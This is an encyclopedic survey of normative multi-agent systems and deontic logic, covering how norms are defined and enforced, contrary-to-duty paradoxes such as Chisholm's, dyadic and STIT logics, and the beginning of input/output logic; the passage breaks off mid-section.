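# Normative multi-agent systems: deontic logic and the contextual activation of norms

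## What a normative multi-agent system is

A normative multi-agent system is a group of artificial agents governed by explicit norms. A norm here is a standing rule that requires, forbids or permits something, usually under stated conditions. These rules exist as separate items that the system, and often the agents too, can consult, apply, break and sometimes change, whereas programmers of ordinary software write the rules into the code itself.

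An agent is a program or robot that acts with some independence. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, cite Michael Wooldridge's view that an agent reacts to its environment, takes the initiative, and interacts and cooperates with other agents. A multi-agent system puts several agents in a shared environment. Derakhshan, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2013), in *Dynamic assignment of roles, rights and responsibilities in normative multi-agent systems*, note that early systems mostly served a single organisation or a closed group of partners, such as national insurance companies reconciling motor claims across borders. Increasingly, the systems are open, so any agent that can connect may join. The designer of an open system does not know the goals of the agents that join, and has to allow for odd decision procedures, malicious aims and bugs.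 Norms are one way to keep the agents' behaviour orderly while leaving them free to make their own decisions.

### Norms and obligations

An agent has an obligation when it must do something, so that failing to do it is a violation. It is under a prohibition when it must not do something, and it has a permission when it may. Logicians write these with deontic operators, the symbols O (obligatory), F (forbidden) and P (permitted), placed in front of an action or a state of affairs. As Derakhshan and colleagues set out, each operator can define the others:

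Oα ⇔ F¬α ⇔ ¬P¬α

An obligation to pay a tax is equivalent to a prohibition on not paying it, and to the absence of permission not to pay. The tax may be due and still go unpaid, so the obligation Oα does not imply α. In the logic of necessity, by contrast, whatever is necessary is also the case.

Norms are distinct from obligations, though the words are used interchangeably in everyday speech. *Normative Systems in Computer Science* (Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2009) includes separating norms from obligations, prohibitions and permissions among its ten guidelines for the field. In an example from Derakhshan and colleagues, a club has a rule that its secretary must distribute an agenda a week before the annual meeting. The rule is in force all year and does not name anyone. Harry is obliged to send out this year's agenda because of the rule and two facts, that he is the secretary and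 that the meeting is approaching. If he resigns, the rule stays the same and his successor takes on the obligation.

Detachment is the step from a conditional norm and the facts to a particular obligation. The norm's activation condition is the fact, event or context that brings it into force. A running system also needs a record of each activated copy of the norm, called a norm instance. A norm and the obligation it produces can have different lifetimes. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, contrast a duty to compensate for damage with a ban on smoking in public buildings. The duty to compensate continues after the accident until a later event ends it. The smoking ban binds visitors only while they are inside. Both norms exist even when nobody has damaged anything and the building is empty.

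### Origins

The logical study of these notions is called deontic logic. Criado Pacheco, in *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, traces it to Leibniz, who in 1671 pointed out an analogy between normative concepts and the concepts of necessity and possibility. Ernst Mally published a formal system in 1926, but it allowed absurd theorems. Georg Henrik von Wright's system of 1951 was the first viable one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* credits it with launching deontic logic as an active research area. Computer scientists held their first workshop on the subject, DEON '91, in Amsterdam in December 1991 (*First International Workshop on Deontic Logic in Computer Science*, 1991). The series has since met about every two years. Its special theme in 2004 was multi-agent systems, and in 2014, according to PhilEvents' *12th International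 Conference on Deontic logic*, it was deontic modalities in natural language. Agent researchers started a parallel series, NorMAS, with a symposium in Hatfield, England, in 2005, followed by seminars at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012. By 2018, PhilEvents listed DEON as the *International Conference on Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

### Definitions

The NorMAS meetings produced the definitions that the field still cites, working from older ones. In 1993, John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa described normative systems as systems in which norms play a role in behaviour and which need normative concepts to be described. In 2001, Andrew Jones and José Carmo proposed that a normative system is a set of agents whose interactions are governed by norms, where the norms prescribe ideal behaviour and actual behaviour may fall short of it. Boella and colleagues rejected the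 2001 definition because it included the agents in the normative system, which they held to be only the body of norms, and because it gave agents no control over the norms.

Their own definition, which later writers call the norm-change definition, describes a normative multi-agent system as a multi-agent system combined with one or more normative systems. The norms are explicit, agents can decide whether to follow them, and the normative systems specify how, and how far, agents may modify them. This adds legislation to Jones and Carmo's definition, because some agents can change the norms while the system runs. The definition assumes nothing about what goes on inside an agent.

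Three years after the Hatfield symposium, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, reported a second definition, known as the mechanism design definition, which participants at the 2007 seminar had agreed on after four days of discussion. It requires a normative multi-agent system to be organised by mechanisms to represent, communicate, distribute, create, modify and enforce norms, to detect which norms exist, to deliberate about them, and to detect when an agent has violated or fulfilled one. Most of what this definition adds to the first makes sense only in an open system. Newcomers do not know the local norms, so someone has to communicate them. Where norms emerge spontaneously among the agents, the platform cannot do all the policing, because nobody programmed it with those norms.

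The new wording reflected a change of outlook. In the older view, which Boella and colleagues call legalistic, norms are a regulatory instrument imposed from above, and agents comply largely because of sanctions. In the interactionist view, norms can also be regularities that arise from below, because agents share goals or values or feel part of a group, and blame or exclusion often takes the place of a formal penalty. When the 2007 participants voted on scenarios for future systems, over half chose social ones such as virtual communities and the online world Second Life, while fewer than a fifth chose classical electronic commerce. Existing systems lagged behind these ambitions. In most advanced cases, agents could add and remove norms by following the rules of the normative system. In simpler ones, they could only communicate and negotiate about explicit norms, or the designer had fixed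 everything in advance.

Andrighetto and colleagues give a third definition, drawn from the social sciences. It treats norms as restrictions on patterns of behaviour that agents pass on to one another, actively or passively, and that have a social function. Such norms should be prescriptive, meaning that those who know a rule also know they may have to answer for breaking it, and followable, meaning that agents are physically able both to comply and not to comply. They should also be contextual. For example, the rules for driving a car are always valid but apply only in traffic. Including context in the definition raises a problem that Andrighetto and colleagues list as open, which is how to specify the contexts in which a norm applies and ensure that an agent can tell which context it is in.

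All these definitions leave open where the norms have to be. On a strong reading, both the agents and the system must hold them explicitly, while on a weak reading they need only appear in the system's overall specification. Andrighetto and colleagues favour the strong reading where the concept risks losing its content, because on the weak reading any design requirement could count as a norm. They grant that the weak reading is sometimes better suited to checking whether a system complies with rules that apply to it, such as legislation.

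Boella and colleagues argued in 2006 for using a logic of norms rather than having a programmer write each rule as a constraint suited to the application. In their view, constraints can represent obligations and prohibitions fairly well, but there is no obvious way to use them to represent permissions, such as permission to access a resource under an access control system. Constraints by themselves also don't determine what should follow a violation.

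### Regimentation and enforcement

A designer can secure compliance with a norm by regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or by enforcement, which leaves violations possible but detects and responds to them, typically with a sanction. In *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, Dastani, Grossi and colleagues built a small programming language that can do either, and their railway station example shows how close the two approaches can be.

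The program has one passenger, who starts off the platform, outside the train and without a ticket. Whenever the passenger acts, the program first updates the physical facts, then applies counts-as rules to derive normative facts from them. These rules are constitutive norms, which specify that one thing counts as another in a given context. Being on the platform without a ticket counts as a violation labelled viol₁, and a separate sanction rule imposes a ten-euro fine for it. Being on the train without a ticket counts as viol⊥, and the language blocks any step that would lead to a state containing viol⊥. A passenger without a ticket can therefore walk onto the platform and be fined, but cannot board the train until they buy a ticket.

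Andrighetto and colleagues point out that a traveller can break a metro gate, even though the gate looks like a regimented norm. They add that the concept of a norm makes little sense where violation is inconceivable. Dastani and colleagues do speak of regimenting norms, and their boarding rule is a regimented norm in that sense. The disagreement is mostly about the word "norm", but it does show a limit to the concept, since a rule that nobody could break would work like a law of physics.

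Designers sometimes choose not to block bad behaviour even when they can, partly because blocking works far better for prohibitions than for obligations. A system can disable a forbidden action, but making an agent perform a required one is harder because, as Derakhshan and colleagues observe, an agent left with only one available action may still do nothing. In an open system, designers also cannot install a norm as one of an agent's beliefs or goals, since, as Criado Pacheco notes, the agents' internal states are inaccessible. Control therefore has to come from the platform around the agents.

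Breaking a rule is also sometimes the right thing to do. Norms may conflict, and the designer may be unable or unwilling to say in advance which should take priority in every situation. Even a norm that conflicts with no other can prescribe the wrong action. Drivers in the United Kingdom must keep to the left, but Derakhshan and colleagues point out that when a landslip blocks the left lane, it would be absurd to hit it or wait for its removal when one could carefully pass on the right. Boella and colleagues likewise warn against regimenting every norm into the system, since norms are general directives that cannot cover all cases. Some sanctions even make violation harmless. A fine for an overdue library book compensates the library, which may benefit more from the fine than from having an unwanted book back on its shelf.

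Preventing violations can also be inconvenient. The simulated station lets people onto the platform unchecked because individual checks would cause queues. And a specification that rules out illegal behaviour altogether contains no instructions for what to do if it happens anyway. Meyer and Wieringa brought deontic logic into system design for this reason.

Enforcement also has weaknesses. It works only on actions the system can observe, monitors miss violations, and agents may find ways to block a sanction. Andrighetto and colleagues also warn that a financial penalty can increase violations by destroying the moral incentive to comply. There is still a strong case for enforcement when agents come from outside the system or circumstances vary more than the designer can foresee. Some early platforms could not support it. AMELI, a platform for running electronic institutions (rule-governed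 online settings such as auction houses), relied on regimentation alone, and Dastani and colleagues designed their language partly to relax that restriction.

### A phone rings in the library

An agent that is free to break norms needs to know which ones apply to it. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) opens with an example. Someone's mobile phone rings in a library. The person answers, whispers "hold on", and goes outside to talk in a normal voice. The paper identifies three norms activated by the situation: you should answer the phone when someone calls you, you should not talk on the phone in a library, and you may whisper briefly in a library.

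They write a norm as a list of context conditions, an arrow, and a deontic operator applied to actions or states:

C₁, …, Cₙ ⇒ D(A₁, …, Aₘ)

Here D stands for O, F or P, and the norm may also deny that the operator applies. In simplified notation, the three norms of the phone call become:

- phone_rings(X) ⇒ O answer(X)
- in(library, X) ⇒ F talk_on_phone(X)
- in(library, X) ⇒ P whisper_briefly(X)

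The ring is an event that activates only the first norm, the obligation to answer. The ban on talking and the permission to whisper have applied since the person entered the library, but neither made any practical difference until the phone rang. The obligation to answer now conflicts with the ban on talking, and the person can satisfy both by answering in a whisper, which is permitted. Walking outside changes the context by making the condition in(library, X) false, so the ban lapses and the conversation can continue at full volume.

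A machine that is to behave as sensibly must solve several problems. The arrow in the formula needs an exact meaning that yields the right obligations from the facts and still yields sensible ones after somebody has broken a rule. Something has to detect when the activation conditions hold and track each agent's obligations until the agent fulfils them or the norm lapses. For a robot with a camera, detection includes recognising that a room full of shelves and desks is a library. When two active norms cannot both be satisfied, the agent needs grounds for preferring one. It also has to acquire the norms, and because few libraries have a sign about brief whispering, much of the evidence has to come from watching what people do and listening to what they tell one another.

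The language people use to state norms can be ambiguous, which makes norms harder to formalize. "You can't talk here" may report a prohibition or a broken microphone, and a formal system needs a single reading before it can apply any logic. Sometimes a listener also needs to know the norm to understand the sentence. If a librarian says "take that outside" to someone holding a ringing phone and a library book, "that" could refer to either object. The ban on phone calls makes it clear that the librarian means the phone.

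## Deontic logic and the trouble with conditional obligations

A norm such as "if you are in a library, do not talk on the phone" needs an exact logical form before a program can reason with it. The natural first candidate is standard deontic logic (SDL), which descends from von Wright's 1951 system. SDL works for simple obligations and prohibitions but has problems with conditional ones, especially those that apply only after somebody has broken another rule. Logicians developed several of its successors to address these problems.

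### Obligation as truth in ideal worlds

SDL explains obligation in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, build a model of the logic from these parts:

- W, a non-empty set of worlds
- R, a relation that links each world to its ideal alternatives, the worlds where everything is as it ought to be
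- V, a valuation, which specifies the worlds in which each basic sentence is true

The truth condition for obligation is then short:

Op is true at world w if and only if p is true at every world v such that Rwv.

"Ann ought to be quiet" is true, for example, if Ann is quiet in all the ideal alternatives to the actual world, even if she is loud in the actual one. A world need not be among its own ideal alternatives, so obligations can be violated, but every world must have at least one ideal alternative. O defines the other two operators, so p is forbidden (O¬p) if it is false in all the ideal alternatives, and permitted (¬O¬p) if it is true in at least one.

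The proof system consists of the tautologies of ordinary propositional logic, two axioms and two rules:

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Axiom D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)
- Modus ponens: from p and p → q, infer q
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then Op is a theorem

Axiom K lets obligations combine. If "p → q" and p both hold in every ideal world, so does q. Axiom D rules out contradictory obligations, because no world can contain both p and ¬p. Necessitation applies only to theorems, so we can't use it to infer that Ann ought to be loud from the fact that she is loud. It does make every tautology obligatory, which is odd but doesn't require anyone to act.

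The arrow in these formulas is the material conditional of elementary logic, so "p → q" is false only when p is true and q is false. It is therefore true whenever p is false, which causes much of the later trouble.

A short derivation shows the logic working properly. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, observe that someone told not to kill must be able to infer that they ought not to kill by strangling. Let k stand for killing and s for strangling:

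1. O¬k (the norm-giver's instruction)
2. ¬k → ¬(k ∧ s) (a tautology, since whoever does not kill does not kill by strangling)
3. O(¬k → ¬(k ∧ s)) (from 2 by necessitation)
4. O¬k → O¬(k ∧ s) (from 3 by axiom K and modus ponens)
5. O¬(k ∧ s) (from 1 and 4 by modus ponens)

An agent needs this kind of inference all the time, because no rulebook lists every way of breaking a rule.

### Ross's paradox

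The same five steps also lead to Ross's paradox. Suppose you ought to mail a letter (Om). If you mail it, then you mail it or burn it, so m → (m ∨ b) is a tautology. Necessitation and axiom K then yield O(m ∨ b), meaning that you ought to mail the letter or burn it. This seems paradoxical because it sounds as though you could do your duty by burning the letter.

The paradox is less damaging than it looks, because the original obligation Om still holds and burning the letter violates it. The logic also does not imply that burning the letter is permitted, since b may be false in every ideal world. According to Pigozzi and van der Torre, logicians typically attribute the paradox to how people interpret "or" in ordinary language, where "mail it or burn it" suggests a free choice.

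One could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the closure principle behind it, that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory. But the ban on strangling depends on the same principle, so Prakken and Sergot want to keep it in at least a restricted form. *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* goes further and proposes to stop identifying obligation with truth in all ideal worlds. It starts instead from a preference relation and the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted. The paper leaves open which kind of preference relation would work best.

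### Jones and his neighbours

Roderick Chisholm published a much more damaging example in 1963. It concerns a man, usually called Jones, whose neighbours need help:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

Sentence 3 states a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that applies only once another obligation has been violated. Such obligations are common. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* mentions apologies for hurting a friend and fines for late library books, and connects the topic to punishment, compensation and damage control.

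Nearly everyone agrees that the four sentences are consistent, that none of them follows from the others, and that Jones, having stayed at home, ought not to tell his neighbours he is coming. A formalisation should preserve all this. Write h for "Jones helps" and t for "Jones tells them". The first and last sentences become Oh and ¬h. In each conditional, the O can go either in front of the whole conditional or in front of its second half, which gives four combinations. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, sets them out:

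| If he goes, he ought to tell them | If he does not go, he ought not to tell them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(h → t) | ¬h → O¬t | Inconsistent |
| h → Ot | ¬h → O¬t | Redundant: h → Ot follows from ¬h |
| O(h → t) | O(¬h → ¬t) | Redundant: O(¬h → ¬t) follows from Oh |
| h → Ot | O(¬h → ¬t) | Redundant: both conditionals follow from the other sentences |

The formalization in the top row is closest to the English, but it is inconsistent. Ot follows from Oh and O(h → t) by axiom K, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. O¬t follows from ¬h and ¬h → O¬t by modus ponens, so he also ought not to tell them. Axiom D rules out holding both Ot and O¬t.

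The other rows are consistent but lose information. Since Jones does not go to help, h is false, so h → Ot is true whatever his obligations are. Similarly, if Jones goes to help in every ideal world, ¬h is false in all of them, so O(¬h → ¬t) and O(¬h → t) are both trivially true. On that reading, it is equally correct that if Jones stays at home he ought to announce his arrival, so he gets no guidance from the contrary-to-duty norm.

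### Some quick repairs

Dropping axiom D would make the contradictory obligations formally consistent. But Ot and O¬t together yield O(t ∧ ¬t), and since anything follows from a contradiction and obligation is closed under logical consequence, everything becomes obligatory. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, everything would then be forbidden as well. In any case, Jones does not seem to face a dilemma, because he should keep quiet.

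Reading "if" as the stronger necessary implication works better. The two conditionals become □(h → Ot) and □(¬h → O¬t), where □ means "in all worlds". Neither follows from the other sentences, and the set is consistent. But O¬t still follows from Jones's failure to go, and Oh still holds, so in every ideal world Jones turns up to help without having told anybody. Pigozzi and van der Torre make this objection with a parallel example, in which a man who should eat no fast food ideally goes to McDonald's and doesn't eat it. The encyclopedia discusses a related result called the "pragmatic oddity". If you ought to keep your promise, ought to apologise if you don't, and then break it, the logic implies that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it.

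One can also use separate operators, O₁ for primary obligations and O₂ for secondary ones, so that O₁t and O₂¬t no longer conflict. This requires deciding in advance which obligations are secondary, and that depends on what other norms there are. Without the norm that Jones ought to go, the norm about staying silent would be primary. A further norm for people who break the secondary norm would need an O₃, and so on.

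Taking time into account also looks promising. Jones ought to tell his neighbours while he can still set off, and ought not to once it is too late, so the two obligations never hold together. But timing can't separate the obligations in some cases. In James Forrester's gentle murder paradox of 1984, you ought not to kill, but if you kill, you ought to kill gently. A gentle murderer breaks the prohibition and obeys the contrary-to-duty norm in one act. Killing gently implies killing, so in SDL the obligation to kill gently yields an obligation to kill, which contradicts the prohibition. Prakken and Sergot add an example that involves no acts, a set of holiday cottage regulations under which there must be no fence, but if there is a fence, it must be white.

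### Ranking worlds from best to worst

Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to SDL dividing worlds only into ideal and non-ideal. A world with a gentle murder and a world with a brutal one are both non-ideal, and SDL cannot express that the second is worse, which would require a ranking of worlds.

In the late 1960s, Bengt Hansson and others, drawing on the theory of rational choice, supplied one. They also replaced the one-place operator O with a two-place, or dyadic, operator. O(q | p) means that q is obligatory given p, and its truth condition uses an ordering of worlds by how good they are:

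O(q | p) is true if and only if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true.

An unconditional obligation Oq is the special case in which p is a tautology, so q must be true in the best worlds overall. P(q | p) holds if at least one of the best p-worlds is a q-world. Conditional obligation is now a basic notion of the logic, whereas in SDL it had to be built from O and the material arrow.

Jones's case needs only four kinds of world, which one can rank from best to worst:

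1. He helps and tells them (h ∧ t).
2. He helps without telling them (h ∧ ¬t).
3. He stays at home and keeps quiet (¬h ∧ ¬t).
4. He stays at home and tells them he is coming (¬h ∧ t).

Jones helps his neighbours in the best world, so Oh is true. The better of the two worlds where he helps is the one where he tells them he is coming, so O(t | h) is true. The better of the two where he stays at home is the one where he keeps quiet, so O(¬t | ¬h) is true. The actual world is one of the bottom two, where he stays at home, so ¬h is true. All four of Chisholm's sentences are therefore true together, none follows from the others, and both conditionals have the same form. Adding norms for progressively worse behaviour only requires a longer ranking. The same method handles the gentle murder paradox by ranking worlds without killing above worlds with gentle killing, and those above worlds with any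 other kind of killing.

Parent (2021) explains in *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic* that "best" has more than one possible meaning. An optimal world is at least as good as every other world under consideration, while a maximal world is one that no other world is better than. The two notions coincide when any two worlds are comparable. But if there are only two worlds and a moral code doesn't rank them against each other, both are maximal and neither is optimal. If obligation means truth in all the optimal worlds, everything is then obligatory, because there is no optimal world to supply a counterexample. A designer whose norms leave some outcomes incomparable therefore has reason to prefer maximality, or to add a condition that excludes such cases.

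### Factual and deontic detachment

Suppose a program has stored O(¬t | ¬h), and learns that Jones has stayed at home. It would be natural for the program to conclude O¬t. This step is factual detachment:

From O(q | p) and p, infer Oq.

Deontic detachment uses an obligation where factual detachment uses a fact:

From O(q | p) and Op, infer Oq.

People rely on both factual and deontic detachment. Willer (2014) points out in *Dynamic Thoughts on Ifs and Oughts* that it is hard to see how conditional obligations could guide anyone's conduct without factual detachment. Deontic detachment lets people work out what several obligations require together, for example that Jones ought to help his neighbours and tell them he is coming.

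Accepting both factual and deontic detachment brings back the contradiction. Factual detachment derives O¬t from ¬h and O(¬t | ¬h), while deontic detachment derives Ot from Oh and O(t | h). Willer describes it as received wisdom that one of the two rules must be rejected, and philosophers have disagreed about which. The semantic theories of David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer keep deontic detachment, while Ana Arregui keeps factual detachment.

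The best-worlds semantics, like the accounts of Lewis and Kratzer, validates deontic detachment but not factual detachment, as the ranking of Jones's worlds shows. If the best worlds are all h-worlds, and the best h-worlds are all t-worlds, then the best worlds are all t-worlds, so deontic detachment holds. Factual detachment fails because Jones is in fact at home, and in the best of the worlds where he is at home he keeps quiet, but O¬t is still false. Ot is true instead, since he tells them in the best world overall. Parent stresses that the treatment of Chisholm's case depends on this failure. If factual detachment were valid, O¬t would also be true and the contradiction would return.

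This is a serious limitation for an agent. The logic can express that silence is obligatory if Jones stays at home, but it doesn't let the agent conclude that silence is obligatory now, even when he does stay there. The same problem arises in the library. The best worlds in which a person is in the library may all be free of phone calls, while in some of the best worlds overall that person is out in the street, talking on the phone. Someone in the library then has a conditional obligation not to talk on the phone, but no unconditional one. Parent and van der Torre (2017) include factual detachment and the detection of violations among ten properties they consider desirable in any method of reasoning about normative systems.

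### Adding more facts

An agent could try to avoid factual detachment by asking what is obligatory given everything it knows. If the agent knows that it is in the library, that the day is Tuesday and that the lights are on, it needs an obligation conditional on all three facts. But the stored norm mentions only the library, and the best-worlds semantics does not allow the agent to add the other two conditions. Adding them would require strengthening of the antecedent, the rule that derives O(q | p ∧ r) from O(q | p). This rule is invalid because in Jones's case it would derive O(t | ¬h), which is false, from Ot, which is true.

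The agent must be able to add harmless facts to an obligation's condition, but not facts that cancel the obligation. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, calls this the strengthening problem and illustrates it with John Horty's example about table manners. The example has three norms: you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus, you ought to eat it with your fingers. A diner served asparagus should conclude that the napkin rule still holds but the rule against eating with fingers does not.

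The ordinary best-worlds semantics also implies that you ought not to be served asparagus. If nobody eats with their fingers in the best worlds, and everybody does in the best asparagus worlds, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. The logic therefore treats being served asparagus as a wrong, when it is only an exception to a rule. Some later systems avoid this conclusion but lose the general rule against eating with one's fingers, a loss Parent calls a drowning effect. A program that checks compliance then has no general rule to check against.

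Parent's own system ranks worlds separately by how ideal and how normal they are, so being served asparagus can be abnormal without being bad. The system also lets the agent withdraw a conclusion that conflicts with new information. In Parent's view, existing logics based on preferences handle violations well, while those based on explicit norms handle exceptions well. Horty identified uniting the two kinds of logic as an open problem in 2014, and Parent still calls it a central challenge.

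### When should an obligation detach?

Many proposals keep factual detachment but restrict it, for example by requiring the condition to be settled, not merely true. Judith DeCew argued that as long as I can still keep my promise, the fact that I am not going to keep it does not oblige me to apologise. I ought to keep it, which would leave nothing to apologise for. Prakken and Sergot use a related notion of context, which is whatever an agent takes for granted when deciding what to do. Someone deciding how to kill takes it for granted that they will kill. The norm-giver need not accept that choice, so a code can consistently forbid killing and also regulate how it is done.

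José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this idea into a logic with two kinds of unconditional obligation. An actual obligation follows from O(q | p) when the agents' decisions have fixed p but q could still be true or false. An ideal obligation follows from it when p would hold whatever the agents decided and q could be true or false. Someone who has decided to break the promise has an ideal obligation to keep it and not to apologise, and an actual obligation to apologise. No contradiction follows, and the logic can record the violation. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) includes this logic among the formal systems it offers for checking the reasoning of language models.

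The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a good objection to the view that the actual obligation should guide action. On that view, I can get rid of my duty to keep a promise by deciding to break it. Intuitively, the duty lasts as long as I can still keep the promise, since I could change my mind.

A more technical problem affects the latest version of the system, from 2022. Kjos-Hanssen (2026), in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, considers an exam with grades A, B, C, D and F. Assume that if the grade is A or B, it ought to be A, and that if it is C or D, it ought to be C. The proof then goes as follows:

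1. In the context "A or B", the grade ought to be A or C, because only the part of an obligation that is possible in a context counts there, and C is impossible in this one.
2. In the context "C or D", the grade ought to be A or C, for the same reason.
3. Something obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in their union, so in the context "A, B, C or D" the grade ought to be A or C.
4. An obligation persists in any narrower context where one can still fulfil it, so in the context "B, C or D" the grade ought to be A or C.
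5. A is impossible in that context, so the grade ought to be C.

A student who cannot get an A is therefore obliged to get a C, even though a B is available. Each principle looks harmless by itself. Kjos-Hanssen also shows that the strongest system Carmo and Jones proposed in 1997 is far too restrictive. Apart from trivial cases, each of its finite models contains exactly one forbidden world, and the only obligation is to avoid it. Such a model cannot represent the several grades of wrongdoing that a contrary-to-duty logic is supposed to distinguish. The proof assistant Lean has checked all these results.

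Willer prefers to keep both detachment rules and give up monotonicity, the principle that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If we learn that Jones ought to help, and ought to tell his neighbours if he does, we conclude that he ought to tell them. If we then learn that he is not going to help, we withdraw that conclusion and conclude instead that he ought not to tell them. Willer compares this to how people use "might". Someone who thinks that Mary might be in Chicago stops thinking so on hearing that she isn't there, and nobody finds this paradoxical.

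A violation can be mistaken for an exception. Prakken and Sergot extend their cottage regulations with a rule that a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The owner of a seaside cottage with a fence has done nothing wrong, because the ban on fences does not apply there. The owner of an inland cottage with a white fence has obeyed the rule about colour but still owes any fine for having a fence. A logic that restores consistency by cancelling the ban whenever there is a fence treats the two owners alike. Willer accepts this point, so he does not model contrary-to-duty reasoning on generalisations with exceptions, such as "birds fly". *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) uses default rules and requires the obligations they produce to be consistent with the facts. In its example, a manager fails to review a budget and so ought not to submit it for approval.

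Other proposals give up different inferences. Pigozzi and van der Torre describe a modified form of deontic detachment, which derives only the joint obligation O(h ∧ t) from Oh and O(t | h). Factual detachment can then add O¬t, provided that Ot cannot be derived from the joint obligation. This requires giving up the closure principle in its general form, which derived the ban on strangling from the ban on killing. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025), which uses a logic programming language, treats obligations as constraints on acceptable outcomes and advises against drawing any conclusions from them.

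Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2025), in *Trivalent Semantics for Conditional Obligations*, object to the dyadic operator because it fuses "if" and "ought" into one symbol, whereas English combines them freely. They return to a one-place O and change the conditional. "If A, then B" has the truth value of B when A is true and is void when A is false, like a called-off bet. Both detachment rules are valid in their logic, but so is the inference from a fact to its permissibility. Once an agent accepts that Jones is not going, it must also accept that he may stay away, which is incompatible with his duty to go. The contradiction disappears because Jones no longer has the primary obligation in that context, so he cannot have violated it.

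### Is the problem solved?

Logicians first test a new deontic logic on contrary-to-duty examples, and the literature on these examples is enormous. Pigozzi and van der Torre report that some researchers no longer consider them a challenge, since "by now we know pretty much everything about them". The two agree that original contributions are difficult, but add that new twists still appear.

Logicians can now easily find a consistent representation of Chisholm's four sentences, and the drawbacks of each treatment are well known. Software can also run many of these logics. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, translate them into higher-order logic, which existing theorem provers can handle. They envisage an ethical reasoner that examines the actions an AI system proposes before the system carries them out, and one of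 their case studies deals with contrary-to-duty rules in European data protection law. Their framework lets users swap one deontic logic for another and compare the results, which is sensible when none is clearly correct.

Won thinks the best-worlds semantics, which many philosophers and linguists take to be free of Chisholm's paradox, still gives the wrong answer. It entails that Jones, who is not going, ought to tell his neighbours that he is. Won distinguishes three situations that Chisholm's sentences could describe. In the first, Jones is out of town but can still catch a train, so he ought to go and tell his neighbours that he is going. In the second, bad weather has stopped all the trains, so he has no obligation to go and ought to keep quiet. In the third, he is a firefighter who has missed the last train. He ought to keep quiet, but he has also failed in a duty that he still has.

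The best-worlds semantics can represent the first two situations by changing which worlds count as possible, but it has no good way to represent the firefighter's. If worlds where he helps still count, the semantics implies that he ought to announce his arrival, and if they don't, it implies that he no longer has a duty to help. Won's explanation is that people use "ought" both to state rules and to judge what somebody should do in the circumstances. The firefighter's duty is a rule that still applies after he misses the train, while the claim that he should keep quiet is a judgement based on the rules and the facts. This is close to the distinction between norms and obligations, which few of the logics above, apart from I/O-style approaches, draw in their formulas.

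Deontic logic has been expected to describe both what would ideally be the case and what people ought to do in the real world. In a 2000 review that Kjos-Hanssen quotes, Jaap Hage doubted that a single logic could do both unless it kept them in separate parts. He credited Carmo and Jones with attempting this separation.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

All the logics so far apply "ought" to states of affairs, but an agent needs to know what it ought to do, and it often cannot control how things turn out. STIT ("sees to it that") logic adds agents and choices, and represents time as a branching tree. At each moment, an agent's action narrows the possible futures, usually leaving more than one, and each future has a value.

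Horty uses a gamble to show that what ought to be can differ from what an agent ought to do. An agent has five dollars and can either keep them or stake them on a bet that will leave it with ten dollars or nothing. In the best possible future, the agent gambles and wins, so by the standard of ideal outcomes it ought to be that the agent gambles. But the odds are unknown, so nothing in the example makes gambling the right choice. Horty therefore ranks actions instead of single futures. One action is better than another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as every outcome of the other, and the reverse does not hold. Neither gambling nor keeping the money is better by this test, so the agent has no obligation to do either.

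With several agents, the uncertainty comes from the others' choices. For example, two drivers meet on a one-lane road and have no time to communicate. They avoid a collision only if exactly one of them swerves. Beforehand, neither swerving nor driving on is the better action for either driver. If both drive on and crash, one of them can say afterwards, "I ought to have swerved". This is true in hindsight, although nobody can blame the driver for not having known it.

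STIT gives a better account of agents than SDL and dyadic deontic logic do, but, as Pigozzi and van der Torre point out, all three describe logical relations between obligations without representing the norms that the obligations come from. None of them therefore explains how a normative multi-agent system gets from its stored norms and the current facts to what each agent must do, which is the step that input/output logic takes as its starting point.

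## Input/output logic, which treats norms as conditional rules

The logics in the previous section give every deontic formula a truth value. That suits statements about someone's obligations, such as "Jones ought to help", but it suits norms less well, because an order such as "John, leave the room!" does not describe anything and so is neither true nor false. Input/output logic treats norms as rules that turn facts into obligations, rather than as formulas.

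### Jørgensen's dilemma

Karpov (2013), in *Why there was no success in resolving Jörgensen's Dilemma*, quotes a puzzle about commands that the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described in 1938. By the usual definition of inference, only sentences that can be true or false can serve as premises or conclusions, which excludes commands. Yet people clearly draw conclusions from commands. If someone tells you to keep your promises, and this is one of your promises, it seems to follow that you should keep it. So either the definition is wrong or there is no logic of norms.

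One could hold that norms have truth values. According to Hansen's *Is there a Logic of Imperatives?*, Kalinowski argued that ordinary people call moral and legal norms true, though most philosophers agree that commands are neither true nor false and can cite Aristotle in support.

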